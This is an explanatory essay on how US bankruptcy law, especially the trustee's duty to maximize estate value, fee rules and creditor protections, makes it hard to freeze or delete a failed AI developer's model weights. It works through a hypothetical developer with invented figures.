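# Bankruptcy trustees' duty to maximize estate value as an obstacle to halting AI work

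## How US bankruptcy works and what freezing an AI model would mean

Bankruptcy is the federal court process through which people and companies in the United States deal with debts they cannot pay. Its rules are in the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress enacted in 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), the Code balances giving honest debtors a fresh start against getting creditors as much of their money back as an orderly process allows. A company that is closing for good has little use for a fresh start, and a corporation that liquidates does not receive a discharge, the legal release from old debts that an individual can get. The aim of repaying creditors therefore determines most of what happens to a failed company's property.

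For an AI developer, that property includes model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or modify the model. Jones (2026) reported in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that in November 2026 the chatbot developer Character.AI was offering its models, training datasets and users' conversations for sale through a federal bankruptcy court. The worry is that a process meant to raise money for creditors would sell a model to the highest bidder when the public interest called for sealing or destroying it.

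### From filing to sale

Exemplar is a hypothetical developer that has trained one large model and sells access to it. It has run out of cash. It owes $60 million to a lender whose loan is secured by all its property, and $200 million to creditors with no collateral, including its cloud provider, customers who paid in advance and people who are suing it.

The case begins when Exemplar files a petition with the bankruptcy court, along with lists of what it owns, what it owes and which contracts still bind it. Creditors can also force a company into bankruptcy, but the Congressional Research Service puts these involuntary petitions at only 2.2 percent of corporate filings between 2007 and 2017.

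Filing creates the estate, which consists of all the property Exemplar owns at that moment and is held for the benefit of its creditors and, if anything is left, its owners. An individual can exempt some belongings, such as clothing and sometimes a home, but a corporation can exempt nothing, so the estate includes the model's weights.

Filing also triggers the automatic stay, which stops most lawsuits and collection against the debtor, even by creditors who have not yet heard of the case. Exemplar's lender therefore cannot seize the weights unless the judge lifts the stay. One ground for lifting it is that the property is worth less than the debts secured on it and the company does not need it to reorganize. The lender could then foreclose and sell the weights. The stay restrains creditors but does not stop the company's own work, so a company that is still operating can keep training models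 and answering users' questions.

What happens next depends on which chapter of the Code Exemplar filed under. Chapter 7 is for companies that are closing. A trustee takes control of the estate from management and sells its assets. Section 704 of the Code, *Duties of trustee*, requires the trustee to "collect and reduce to money the property of the estate". Justia's *The Role of the Case Trustee in Chapter 7* explains that the trustee can keep the business running only for a limited period, with the court's permission, and only if that helps creditors and the liquidation. Exemplar's app would probably go offline within days.

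Chapter 11 is for companies that keep operating while they reorganize their debts or sell the business. It rests on the idea that a running business is often worth more than its parts. Exemplar could carry on its ordinary business without the court's permission. With the court's approval, it could also borrow new money by promising to repay the new lender ahead of other creditors. It would need the judge's permission for anything out of the ordinary, including selling its main asset.

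Companies in Chapter 11 often sell assets. In a section 363 sale, named after another provision of the Code, the company usually first signs an agreement with a stalking horse, a bidder whose price sets the minimum. It then holds an auction and asks the judge to approve what the law firm Goodwin's *Top 10 Questions About Bankruptcy Sales* calls the "highest or otherwise best" bid. The buyer takes the property free and clear of earlier liens, claims and other interests.

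After such a sale, Exemplar has little left except money and creditors to pay. The case can end with a liquidating plan that creditors vote on, a move to Chapter 7, or dismissal by the judge.

### Who is in control

Most companies in Chapter 11 have no trustee, though people who discuss this problem tend to speak as if every bankrupt company had one. According to the U.S. Courts guide *Chapter 11*, a trustee is appointed "only in a small number of cases". In a streamlined track for small businesses, a trustee always serves, but management normally keeps control. Otherwise, a judge orders the appointment for cause, such as fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or because it would serve the interests of creditors and owners.

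Usually the company's managers stay in charge, and the company takes on a second legal identity as debtor in possession. Congress chose this arrangement because it thought existing managers were generally best able to rescue a business. So the people who built Exemplar's model would probably decide what to do with it, and some of them may have strong views about its dangers.

Even if they stay in charge, they are not free to act on those views. Section 1107 of the Code makes the debtor in possession a fiduciary, meaning it is legally required to act for the benefit of others. It has a trustee's powers and, according to U.S. Courts, all of a trustee's duties except the investigative ones, so it owes creditors the same duty over the value of the estate that a trustee would. A founder who was willing to delete the weights a month before filing must now manage them for the benefit of Exemplar's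 creditors, including its lender and cloud provider.

The U.S. Trustee is a separate official who works under the Attorney General, monitors cases and can ask a judge to put a case trustee in charge, but does not run the company or sell its property. The U.S. Trustee also appoints a creditors' committee, usually from the holders of the seven largest unsecured claims. The committee consults with management, investigates its conduct and can hire lawyers with the court's approval. Its members would be among the first to ask why Exemplar was turning down money.

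### Who gets paid

The money from a sale is paid out in a fixed order, and each group must receive everything it is owed before the next receives anything. Secured creditors, lenders with a claim on particular property, come first and are paid from that property. The administrative costs of the bankruptcy follow, including fees for lawyers and bankers and the expenses of running the company during the case. Certain debts to employees and tax authorities are next. Other unsecured creditors, who have no claim on any particular property, then share what is left in proportion to what each is owed. Owners come last. DailyDAC, a publication on distressed companies, notes that this order applies both in Chapter 7 and under a Chapter 11 plan.

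The table below shows this calculation for Exemplar. The last column assumes that the company sold everything except the weights and that this lowered the price by $20 million. All the figures are invented.

| Who is waiting | Amount due | From a $100 million sale | From an $80 million sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lender | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
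| Employees and tax authorities with priority | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Other unsecured creditors | $200 million | $20 million | nothing |
| Owners | whatever remains | nothing | nothing |

The unsecured creditors recover ten cents on the dollar at the higher price and nothing at the lower one, while the lender and the lawyers receive the same amount either way. In this example, the whole cost of holding back the weights falls on the unsecured creditors, who include the people who were suing Exemplar for harm. A different debt structure would shift that cost. If the lender's claim were $150 million, for instance, the lender would bear it, and the unsecured creditors would get nothing at either price.

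Creditors can agree to take less than the ordinary order of payment gives them, but without that agreement, courts have limited room to change the order. In 2017 the Supreme Court considered a Chapter 11 case that had ended in a negotiated dismissal, with a payout that skipped a group of former truck drivers. It held that bankruptcy courts may not approve dismissals that depart from the ordinary order unless the affected creditors consent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corporation*.

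### What halting AI work can mean

"Halting AI work" can mean different things, and bankruptcy affects each differently. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguish between the powers to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further training that changes what a model can do). They list securing model weights as a separate task. The halt they have in mind is worldwide and coordinated by governments. For a single failed company, the useful distinction is between stopping its training and service, sealing its weights and deleting them.

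Bankruptcy can stop training and service without anyone intending it. A company that cannot pay for computing has to switch things off, at once in most Chapter 7 cases and perhaps after some months in Chapter 11. But the model still exists after the company collapses. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips used for AI, to train, yet a single cluster of only a few can run it. A buyer could restart Exemplar's service, or remove its safeguards, with a small fraction of the hardware that Exemplar once rented.

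Sealing the weights means keeping them intact while nobody runs, trains or transfers them. One advantage is that sealing is reversible, and Barnett and colleagues say the design of a halt must consider how to reverse it once safety is assured. Sealing also requires a custodian with money. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and attract thieves ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A company near collapse is poorly placed to resist even less capable ones, since distressed companies have often cut security spending and staff, as the law firm Baker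 Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* points out. The bankruptcy estate is also temporary. Section 704 requires the trustee to close it as quickly as the interests of those involved allow, so somebody else would then have to guard the weights and pay for it.

Deleting the weights removes the need for a guard, but it is hard to know that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and copies may sit in backups, on a cloud provider's servers or with a business partner. Barnett argues that once others know a model exists, it could be infeasible to prove to them that no copy remains, even if that were true. Barnett has in mind rival governments that need to convince each other, which is a demanding test. A bankruptcy judge would more likely accept sworn statements from the people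 who had access. Those statements would be some evidence of deletion, but they could not account for a copy that none of those people knew about.

Freezing a model here means sealing or deleting it, so that nobody runs it, trains it further or transfers it. A bankruptcy does not ordinarily lead to a freeze. The weights may go to a buyer, to a lender that has persuaded the judge to lift the stay, or to the same company after it has reorganized. If they are burdensome or worth too little to keep, the trustee may abandon them, which normally returns them to the debtor. In each case, someone still has a working model. A freeze can happen only if someone proposes it and has legal grounds for it.

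### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that bankruptcy law stands in the way of a freeze runs as follows:

1. Whoever controls the estate must maximize its value.
2. Weights are worth more sold than frozen.
3. Courts approve the most valuable bid.
4. No other law intervenes.

If all four are true, a failed developer's weights go to the highest bidder, regardless of what that buyer plans to do with them, and the managers cannot freeze the model even if they would prefer to.

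"Value" and "worth" here refer to money that reaches the estate. A model could be dangerous to the public and still sell for a good price, and the argument depends on the price. It also fails if any of its premises is false. The duty to maximize value would not by itself prevent a freeze if nobody wanted to buy the model. Managers' duty to seek the most money would not settle the outcome if judges could accept a lower bid from someone who promised to keep the weights sealed. A statute or government order from outside bankruptcy law could also forbid a transfer that the managers, the creditors and the judge all favored.

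The argument would not apply to a government receivership with a mandate to wind a firm down, because shutting down the work would be part of the receiver's job, and the receiver would not have to show that creditors gained from it.

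## The duty to maximize the value of the estate

The word "maximize" does not appear in the Bankruptcy Code's lists of a trustee's duties, although lawyers and judges speak of the duty to maximize the value of the estate as though Congress had enacted it in those words. Courts developed the duty from a narrower instruction about liquidating companies, then extended it to companies that are reorganizing. The argument's first premise, that whoever controls the estate must maximize its value, is therefore close to literally true in Chapter 7 and less certain in Chapter 11, where most large companies file.

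### What Congress wrote

Section 704(a)(1) requires a Chapter 7 trustee to turn the property of the estate into money and close the case as quickly as is "compatible with the best interests of parties in interest". The Senate committee described this as the trustee's "principal duty" in a 1978 report, which is reprinted with the section in the U.S. Code.

Grammatically, the phrase "best interests" applies to how fast the trustee closes the estate. Exemplar's trustee could rely on it to wait three months for a better market for the model's weights. It is much harder to read as permission to keep the weights off the market for reasons other than money when somebody wants to buy them. Congress has written other goals into section 704 when it wanted them there. For instance, a trustee closing a hospital must try to move the patients to a nearby provider of reasonable quality, but no such instruction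 exists for AI models.

Section 1106 lists the duties of a Chapter 11 trustee, which include only some of those in section 704. The trustee must account for property, object to improper claims, answer requests for information and file a final report, but does not have to turn property into money. Instead, the trustee must investigate the company in preparation for a plan, the document that settles what each creditor receives and what happens to the business. The trustee must then file a plan as soon as practicable or explain why the case should end or move to Chapter 7. Section 1107 takes the duties of a debtor in possession from the same list, so Exemplar's managers do not have to turn property into money either.

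### Where the duty to maximize comes from

The usual authority for the duty is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case about attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's legal advice confidential. The Commission was investigating a Chicago brokerage over suspected misuse of customers' money. Gary Weintraub, the brokerage's former lawyer, refused to answer 23 questions, citing the privilege. By then the brokerage was in Chapter 7, and its trustee waived the privilege. The former managers objected that the trustee had no power to do so, but all eight justices who took part sided with the trustee.

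To decide who controlled the privilege, the justices compared the jobs of trustees and directors in a bankrupt company. In a list of the trustee's powers and duties, they wrote that the trustee "has the duty to maximize the value of the estate", citing section 704 and a 1979 district court decision. Nobody in the case had disputed this, so the justices had no reason to explain what counts as value, or what a trustee should do when maximizing it conflicts with something else.

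The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had used almost the same words in its reply brief. Weintraub's side had argued that a trustee works for creditors and so should not control the privilege of a company with shareholders. The Commission answered that shareholders also want the estate to be worth as much as possible, so a trustee who pursues value serves both groups. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the trustee owes the duty to shareholders as well as creditors, although shareholders are paid last. It added that the directors of a debtor in possession owe essentially the same duty as a trustee, and courts have relied on that remark to apply the duty in Chapter 11.

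People with competing financial claims on a company can thus share the goal of maximizing its value. The reasoning did not include people with no financial claim, such as those a dangerous model might hurt.

Hampson (2025), in *Bankruptcy Fiduciaries*, argues that courts have stretched *Weintraub* too far. Any trustee must obey the document that created the trust, and for a bankruptcy estate the nearest equivalent is the Bankruptcy Code. In Chapter 7 the Code's purpose is an orderly liquidation, so the trustee should maximize what the property brings in. In Chapter 11 the purpose is to reach a plan, if one is possible. The duty there is to "clear runway," Hampson's phrase for keeping the business intact while the parties negotiate.

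On this view, Exemplar's managers could not delete the weights early in a Chapter 11 case, because that would destroy the main asset. They should also hesitate to sell the whole company in a section 363 sale before creditors had voted. Hampson would have them sell through a plan whenever feasible, and concedes that this goes against current practice, in which section 363 sales of whole companies have become a common way out of Chapter 11.

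Hampson goes further for companies whose charters commit them to a public benefit. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, a form that Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Hampson imagines a delivery company that runs expensive, low-emission trucks because its charter commits it to the environment. Its trustee should keep those trucks on the road while a plan is still possible, even though ordinary trucks would be more profitable. By the same logic, the managers of a bankrupt developer whose charter named AI safety could weigh safety against price.

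Hampson's reading fits the text of section 1106 better than the usual slogan, but it is still a scholar's proposal, and a manager who acted on it would take a risk. Courts agree that a debtor in possession owes fiduciary duties to the estate, but disagree about whether those duties come from federal or state law, and whether they resemble a trustee's or a corporate director's. Hampson's point about charters depends partly on a federal statute that requires trustees to manage property according to state law, and only a few courts have applied that statute to fiduciary duties. Even if Hampson is right, a charter could not override the protections of secured creditors or the rules for approving a plan.

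### What counts as value, and for whom

In Chapter 7, value means cash, because the trustee has to reduce the property to money. A Chapter 11 plan can pay creditors in cash, new debt, shares in the reorganized company or a stake in a future lawsuit. When judges compare bids, they can also consider how likely each one is to close. Value in Chapter 11 still mostly means money, though the timing and risk vary.

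Some creditors want more than money. A supplier may want to keep a customer, and employees may want to keep their jobs. Hampson observes that abuse victims in the bankruptcies of Catholic dioceses have sought acknowledgment of responsibility and a commitment to change in addition to compensation. Hampson suggests calling this "broad creditor value" and wants the U.S. Trustee to consider it when choosing a creditors' committee. The people suing Exemplar might similarly prefer a sealed model to slightly more money. Their wishes would carry weight because they are creditors, but the cloud provider is also a creditor and would probably prefer the money.

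The Code does not define "parties in interest," but the phrase covers somewhat more than creditors. For Chapter 11, section 1109 gives an open-ended list of parties who may be heard, including the debtor, the trustee, creditors, shareholders and their committees. In *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Gypsum* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an insurer that would have to pay the claims against a bankrupt company also qualifies, because the plan could affect it directly and adversely. A safety group that fears what a buyer might do with Exemplar's model would find it harder to qualify, because it has no money or legal right at stake in the case and the harm it fears depends on what the buyer does later. The U.S. Trustee, who can be heard on any issue in any case, would be better placed to raise this concern.

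But a right to speak in court does not mean that the managers owe the speaker anything. The judge may listen to an insurer or a government official, but the managers owe creditors and shareholders the duty to maximize the estate's value.

Shareholders matter most when the estate is solvent. Suppose Exemplar's property sells for $400 million and its debts and costs come to $280 million. Leaving interest aside, the owners receive $120 million. If holding back the weights lowers the price by $20 million, creditors are still paid in full and the owners receive $100 million. The owners can decide to accept that loss, which would be simple if the founders held all the shares. But if venture funds and former employees held some of them, any of these shareholders could object that the managers were giving away the shareholders' money.

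Creditors can choose to give up money, but a majority cannot easily make that choice for everyone. Under section 1129(a)(7), each creditor whose rights a Chapter 11 plan alters must either accept the plan or receive at least as much as a Chapter 7 liquidation would have paid. A creditor who votes no keeps that protection even if all the others vote yes. So although Chapter 11 does not instruct the trustee to reduce property to money, the plan must still give every dissenter at least what they would have received if a Chapter 7 trustee had sold the weights.

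In the earlier example, keeping the weights out of the sale cut the proceeds from $100 million to $80 million and cost the unsecured creditors their ten cents on the dollar. Assume that a Chapter 7 trustee could also have raised $100 million. If creditors owed $150 million agreed to forgo payment, the plan would need to pay ten cents on the dollar only on the other $50 million of claims. That would cut the cost of a freeze from $20 million to $5 million. The $80 million would already have gone to the lender, the costs of the case and the priority claims, so the $5 million would have to come from another source, such as a donor or a government.

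Chapter 7 has no plan for creditors to vote on, so each creditor would have to waive its own claim. If one large creditor refused, the trustee could still have a duty to sell.

### Personal liability

A trustee who ignores the duty may be personally liable. The leading case, *Mosser v. Darrow* (1951), predates the present Code. Darrow was the reorganization trustee for two trusts that held real estate companies. He hired two of the trusts' promoters, who would work for him only if they could keep trading the companies' bonds for their own profit. They bought bonds and resold them to Darrow at a higher price, sometimes on the same day.

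Darrow made nothing from the trading, and nobody accused him of corruption. The Supreme Court nevertheless ordered him to pay $43,447.46 to cover what his employees had gained. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the most effective way to ensure good administration was "personal liability for the consequences of forbidden acts". He added that courts would probably protect trustees from heavy liability for disinterested mistakes in business judgment, but that Darrow had knowingly authorized the trading.

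A trustee who deleted Exemplar's weights because the model seemed dangerous would, like Darrow, gain nothing personally. The deletion would also be deliberate, and it would be hard to call it a mistake in business judgment when the trustee meant to give up the money.

Trustees can also be liable for doing too little. *In re Michelle Evon Rollins* (McManus, 1994) concerned a Chapter 7 trustee in California who learned that the debtor was due an inheritance but waited four months to follow it up. In the meantime, the executor's lawyer mailed the debtor $22,378.41, and she later disappeared with it. McManus, the bankruptcy judge, ordered the trustee to pay that amount to the estate, holding that collecting and preserving property was a trustee's primary duty and that the trustee had no discretion about whether to do it.

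*Trustees Beware* (Bazian, 2012) reviews a split among federal appeals courts over when trustees are personally liable. Hampson reports that some courts do not hold them liable for mere negligence, but that leniency would do little to protect a trustee who destroyed a valuable asset on purpose.

Both cases also suggest a safer option. In *Mosser*, Jackson noted that when a decision is difficult, trustees can notify creditors and ask the court for instructions. According to McManus, a trustee who discloses all the relevant facts, obtains an order and then follows it may be immune from personal liability. A trustee can therefore still pursue a freeze despite the threat of liability, but has a strong reason to ask the court first, at a hearing where creditors can object and the judge has to find a legal basis for agreeing.

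### How trustees and managers are paid

Trustees also have a financial reason to sell. Section 326(a) of the U.S. Code's *Limitation on compensation of trustee* bases the maximum fee on how much money the trustee pays to creditors and other parties. For a trustee who pays out $1 billion, the calculation is as follows.

| Money paid out | Maximum rate | Maximum fee |
|---|---|---|
| First $5,000 | 25% | $1,250 |
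| Next $45,000 | 10% | $4,500 |
| Next $950,000 | 5% | $47,500 |
| Remaining $999 million | 3% | $29,970,000 |
| **Total: $1 billion** | | **$30,023,250** |

The figure of about $30.02 million is a ceiling, and the judge can award less. But since 2005 the Code has required judges to treat a trustee's pay as a commission, so the fee usually rises with the amount distributed. At Exemplar's scale, if holding back the weights reduced the payout from $100 million to $80 million, the ceiling would fall from about $3.02 million to $2.42 million, and the trustee could lose $600,000. If the weights were the only asset and the trustee froze them without payment, the commission would be zero.

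Giving the weights to a safe custodian would not help the trustee either. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided in 1998 that "moneys disbursed" does not include property that a trustee hands over unsold. A trustee who gave the weights to a government laboratory would therefore earn no commission on the transfer. If the laboratory paid $20 million for them and the trustee passed the money on to creditors, the trustee could earn the same commission as on a sale to a competitor, because the formula depends on the money paid out and not on what the buyer plans to do.

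The incentive weakens when the estate is solvent, because money returned to the debtor does not count toward the ceiling on the trustee's fee. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Arizona applied that exclusion in calculating a Chapter 7 trustee's fee. In a 2020 case summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute, a judge in Arizona also refused a commission on surplus funds that went to nonprofits that stood in for a dissolved debtor. If Exemplar sold for $400 million, as in the example, the trustee would earn a commission on the $280 million for creditors and costs, but not on the surplus. A freeze that reduced the surplus by $20 million would not change the trustee's fee.

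Debtors in possession receive no such commission. The U.S. Code's *Rights, powers, and duties of debtor in possession* does not give them a trustee's right to compensation. Exemplar's managers would receive salaries and perhaps court-approved bonuses. Some would hope to work for the buyer. Others might care more about how the model was used than about the price, particularly if their shares were already worthless.

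The managers' advisers could have a more direct interest in a sale. Companies in Chapter 11 often hire investment bankers, whose contracts commonly include a success fee that is due when a deal closes and is often a percentage of its value. A banker with a 2 percent fee would earn $2 million from a $100 million sale, but would not collect it if Exemplar sealed its weights and nobody bought the business. Many companies also appoint new directors to oversee the bankruptcy. Hampson cites research questioning the independence of these directors, who come from a small pool and do the job repeatedly. Directors who want to be appointed again have little to gain from a reputation for turning down offers.

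Creditors would find it hard to sue the managers afterward. A claim that the managers breached their duties normally belongs to the estate, which the managers control, and companies often ask the judge to release directors and officers from liability when a sale or plan goes through. Managers face most of the pressure while the case is still open. Judges give their business decisions some deference but look more closely than they would outside bankruptcy. Unhappy creditors can ask the judge to appoint a trustee or, if there is cause, move the case to Chapter 7. A move to Chapter 7 is the most serious threat to a freeze, because a trustee would replace the managers and would have to turn the weights into money.

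### Whether bankruptcy should serve anyone else

These rules reflect an old dispute over what bankruptcy is for. Thomas Jackson and Douglas Baird, two law professors writing mainly in the 1980s, held that it should solve the one problem of creditors racing to seize what they can from a company that cannot pay everyone. The race may destroy a business that would have been worth more whole. Bankruptcy, in their view, replaces it with a collective process that creditors would have agreed to in advance if they could have bargained with one another. The process should get the most for creditors as a group while respecting the rights they had before the case began.

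Jackson and Baird thought that workers, neighbors and the environment mattered, but that laws protecting them should apply to every company, solvent or not. A rule that applied only in bankruptcy would give people an incentive to push companies into bankruptcy to gain the rule, or keep them out to avoid it. In a 1984 article on toxic waste, they applied the same reasoning to cleanup costs, arguing that the government's claim should have the same priority in bankruptcy as outside it.

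Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor and later a U.S. senator, replied in *Bankruptcy Policy* (1987) that this was far too simple. A company's failure also hurts people with no formal claim on it, including employees who will struggle to find other work, suppliers who lose a customer and towns that lose tax revenue. Warren argued that Congress had these groups in mind when it gave companies a chance to reorganize, and that bankruptcy law inevitably determines how the losses are spread. In a later article, Warren still listed enhancing the failing company's value among the system's aims. Another aim was to stop the parties who had dealt with the company from passing the costs of its failure to the public.

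Jackson and Baird's view implies that if a solvent developer may lawfully sell a dangerous model's weights, a bankrupt one should sell them too, for the best price. A legislature that considers such sales dangerous should ban them for everyone, including bankruptcy trustees. This approach would leave the public exposed if legislators had not acted by the time the company failed. It would also prevent a bankruptcy judge, who may have no expertise in AI, from setting safety policy in a debt case.

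Warren's view leaves more room for a freeze without clearly supporting one. The people Warren wanted to protect mostly benefit when a business survives, and Exemplar's employees and customers would probably want a buyer to keep the model running. Those at risk from the model are mostly strangers to the company, and they would be harmed by the model's continued use, whereas the harms Warren described came from a company's collapse. Warren's aim of keeping costs away from the public helps the case for a freeze more, because creditors who recover more money when a buyer can remove the model's safeguards may be gaining at other people's expense. But Warren's account is of bankruptcy policy, and a judge who accepted it would still need a provision of the Code to act on.

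In *Law v. Siegel* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that bankruptcy judges cannot use section 105(a), which lets them issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Bankruptcy Code, to override a specific provision of the Code, even against a dishonest debtor. A Chapter 7 debtor had invented a mortgage on his house to keep its value from creditors, and the trustee spent more than $500,000 on legal fees, largely to expose the fraud. The bankruptcy judge let the trustee take the debtor's $75,000 homestead exemption, the protected share of the house's value, toward those costs. The Supreme Court reversed because another section protected the exemption from the costs of the case.

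*Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) concerned the maker of the opioid OxyContin. The Sackler family, which owned the company, had offered as much as $6 billion toward its reorganization. In return, the plan would have ended opioid lawsuits against the family, including those of people who had not agreed to give them up. The Court held, five to four, that the Code did not authorize such a release. The plan's supporters had relied on a clause allowing a plan to include "any other appropriate provision" consistent with the Code. The majority read those words in light of the items listed before them, which deal with the debtor and its rights and responsibilities.

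In both cases, the Court struck down an order that would have brought money into the estate. So neither the duty to maximize value nor a judge's sense of what is fair or useful can override the Code.

These decisions would hinder a judge who wanted to freeze Exemplar's weights on safety grounds alone. In Chapter 7, ordering the weights deleted over creditors' objections, when a buyer wanted them, would conflict with the instruction in section 704 to turn property into money. In Chapter 11, the judge could refuse to approve a particular sale, but the company would then keep the weights and no one would have to seal them. A freeze written into a Chapter 11 plan would have a firmer basis, because a plan may keep, transfer or sell the debtor's own property, and creditors could vote on it. Any creditor who rejected the plan could still demand what a Chapter 7 sale would have paid them.

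## What a bankrupt AI developer owns and whether its work stops

The argument's second premise is that weights are worth more sold than frozen. A frozen model earns nothing for creditors, so on price alone almost any offer beats a freeze. But the premise can fail if the company has no right to transfer the weights, if nobody wants them, or if guarding and selling them would cost more than a buyer would pay. The premise also doesn't cover the company's training, which may stop for lack of money months before anyone buys the model.

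### Whether the company may keep training

Under section 721, a Chapter 7 trustee needs the court's permission to keep the business running. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chapter 7 Monthly Operating Reports* tells trustees to discuss the operation and its cash controls with the local U.S. Trustee's office before seeking permission. A trustee who gets permission must then file monthly reports. Given these requirements, Exemplar's trustee would keep the business running only if doing so raised the sale price.

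In an unusual case, the duty to maximize value could keep training going even in a liquidation. The U.S. Code's *Authorization to operate business* (2024) reprints a Senate committee's example of a watch company whose trustee assembles movements and cases into finished watches, which sell for much more than the parts. An unfinished training run could also be worth much more once completed. Suppose Exemplar was two weeks from completing a model that would sell for $40 million more than the half-trained version, and two weeks of computing cost $5 million. The trustee would have good grounds to ask the judge for permission to finish.

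In Chapter 11, section 1108 lets a company carry on its ordinary business without permission, so Exemplar's managers could probably continue a training run already under way at filing. But a party in interest can ask the judge to restrict or stop operations, after notice and a hearing. McDonald, writing for the law firm Weil's restructuring blog, notes that orders under section 1108 can limit a debtor in possession's power to operate. Such an order is probably the Code's most direct way to stop a bankrupt developer's training, though it would leave the weights intact. The section gives no test for when a judge should act, and judges are reluctant to run businesses. In an early case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Utah sided with a trustee over how to run a company, refused to hear the debtor's evidence, and then refused to replace the trustee. An argument that training endangered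 the public would be much more unusual than a creditor's complaint that it was wasting Exemplar's cash.

### Cash, staff and computing contracts

A bankrupt developer usually runs out of money before anyone asks a judge to intervene. Training is expensive and brings in no revenue until the model is finished, whereas a running service at least has paying customers. The invented budget below shows what Exemplar would save each month by stopping training.

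| Monthly budget | Training continues | Training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | $6 million | $6 million |
| Computing for the service | $4 million | $4 million |
| Staff who run the service | $1 million | $1 million |
| Computing and researchers for training | $10 million | nothing |
| **Result** | **$9 million loss** | **$1 million surplus** |

Training throughout a three-month sale process would leave the estate $30 million worse off. Exemplar would have to borrow most of that under section 364, which governs new loans during a bankruptcy. A company may take ordinary trade credit without the judge's approval, but it needs approval for other borrowing. If nobody will lend on normal terms, the judge can let a new lender be repaid ahead of the other costs of the case or give it a claim on property not already pledged to another lender. The judge can even place the new lender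 ahead of an existing secured creditor if the existing creditor's position is adequately protected.

New lenders often insist on a budget and a deadline for selling the business, and they would have little reason to pay for Exemplar's training. A $27 million loan to cover three months of losses would be repaid from the sale price before unsecured creditors received anything. In the earlier example, those creditors would receive only $20 million from a $100 million sale. Training would have to raise the price by more than $30 million to leave them better off. A smaller loan to keep the service running, so that a buyer could take over its customers, would be easier to justify.

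Even that loan may be hard to get. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, February 2026) warns that AI companies may struggle to finance a Chapter 11 case when it is unclear which assets they own and whether a lender can take a claim on them. The service may also lose money. Baker Donelson attributes the expected failures of AI startups partly to inference costs that grow faster than revenue. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported from court filings that Character.AI was still spending more cash than it took in. Its service still kept running so that a buyer could take it over.

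Training may also stop because staff leave. Bankruptcy does not oblige researchers to stay, and those who were building the next model have the least to do once the company focuses on a sale. The Code also restricts the bonuses a bankrupt company can pay to keep its executives. A buyer may struggle to improve a model without people who understand it, and Baker Donelson warns that a model's value may collapse if key engineers leave.

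Section 365 determines what happens to the computing contracts. It applies to executory contracts, under which both sides still have substantial obligations, and lets the company keep the good ones and reject the rest. To keep a contract, Exemplar must make up missed payments and show that it can meet its future obligations. It may then be able to transfer the contract to a buyer. A Chapter 7 trustee generally has 60 days to decide, after which the law treats the contract as rejected, while a company in Chapter 11 can usually wait until the judge confirms a plan. Until the decision is made, Exemplar pays for the computing it uses.

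Suppose Exemplar has promised to rent $8 million of computing a month for another year. If it stops training, it will want to reject that contract. Rejection counts as a breach, and the cloud provider's claim for damages joins those of the other unsecured creditors. If the provider could not rent the chips to anyone else, it could claim $96 million, on top of the existing $200 million of unsecured claims. Unsecured creditors would then receive about seven cents on the dollar from a $100 million sale, instead of ten.

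Exemplar's computing contract is an asset if the price of computing has risen since the company signed it. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by the law firm Spencer Fane, ranks a failed AI company's computing contracts a close second in value to its data. A buyer might pay Exemplar for the right to rent its chips at the old price. Exemplar's training would then end, and another company would use the same chips for its own model.

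### What the estate owns when it owns weights

Section 541, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *The Toolbox*, gives the estate the property a company owns at filing, the products of that property, and anything the estate acquires later. A checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training, would therefore belong to the estate even if Exemplar made it after filing.

The estate gets only the rights that the company had, and it is unclear what rights a developer has in its weights. Copyright is doubtful because it requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a work a machine generated autonomously could not be registered for copyright. That case was about a model's output, but the same reasoning might apply to weights, because a training algorithm sets the individual numbers. Exemplar could reply that its engineers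 designed the model and chose the data, but those choices may not count as authorship of the numbers.

Trade secret law is a better fit. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Baker Donelson writes that weights are "commonly protected, if at all, as trade secrets". A developer that laid off its security team might have trouble proving it took such steps. If someone published the weights, Exemplar could sue whoever leaked them, but it would struggle to make them secret again.

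Exemplar's weights are part of the estate even if intellectual property law protects them only weakly, because Exemplar still controls the files and can sell access to them. But weak protection reduces what a buyer will pay. Feldsher, Alderson and Holihan (2026) of the law firm Morgan Lewis point out that the Bankruptcy Code recognizes intellectual property only to the extent that other law protects it, and that AI assets without such protection may have limited value. A buyer of Exemplar's weights would mostly be paying for a file that few others have.

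Lenders face the same uncertainty. A lender that takes a claim on all of a company's property normally files a public notice describing that property. Baker Donelson advises lenders to check that their claims cover the company's specific AI assets, since weights may not fit standard descriptions. If Exemplar's lender had made a mistake, the trustee might be able to cancel its claim on the weights, and the money from selling them would be shared more widely among creditors.

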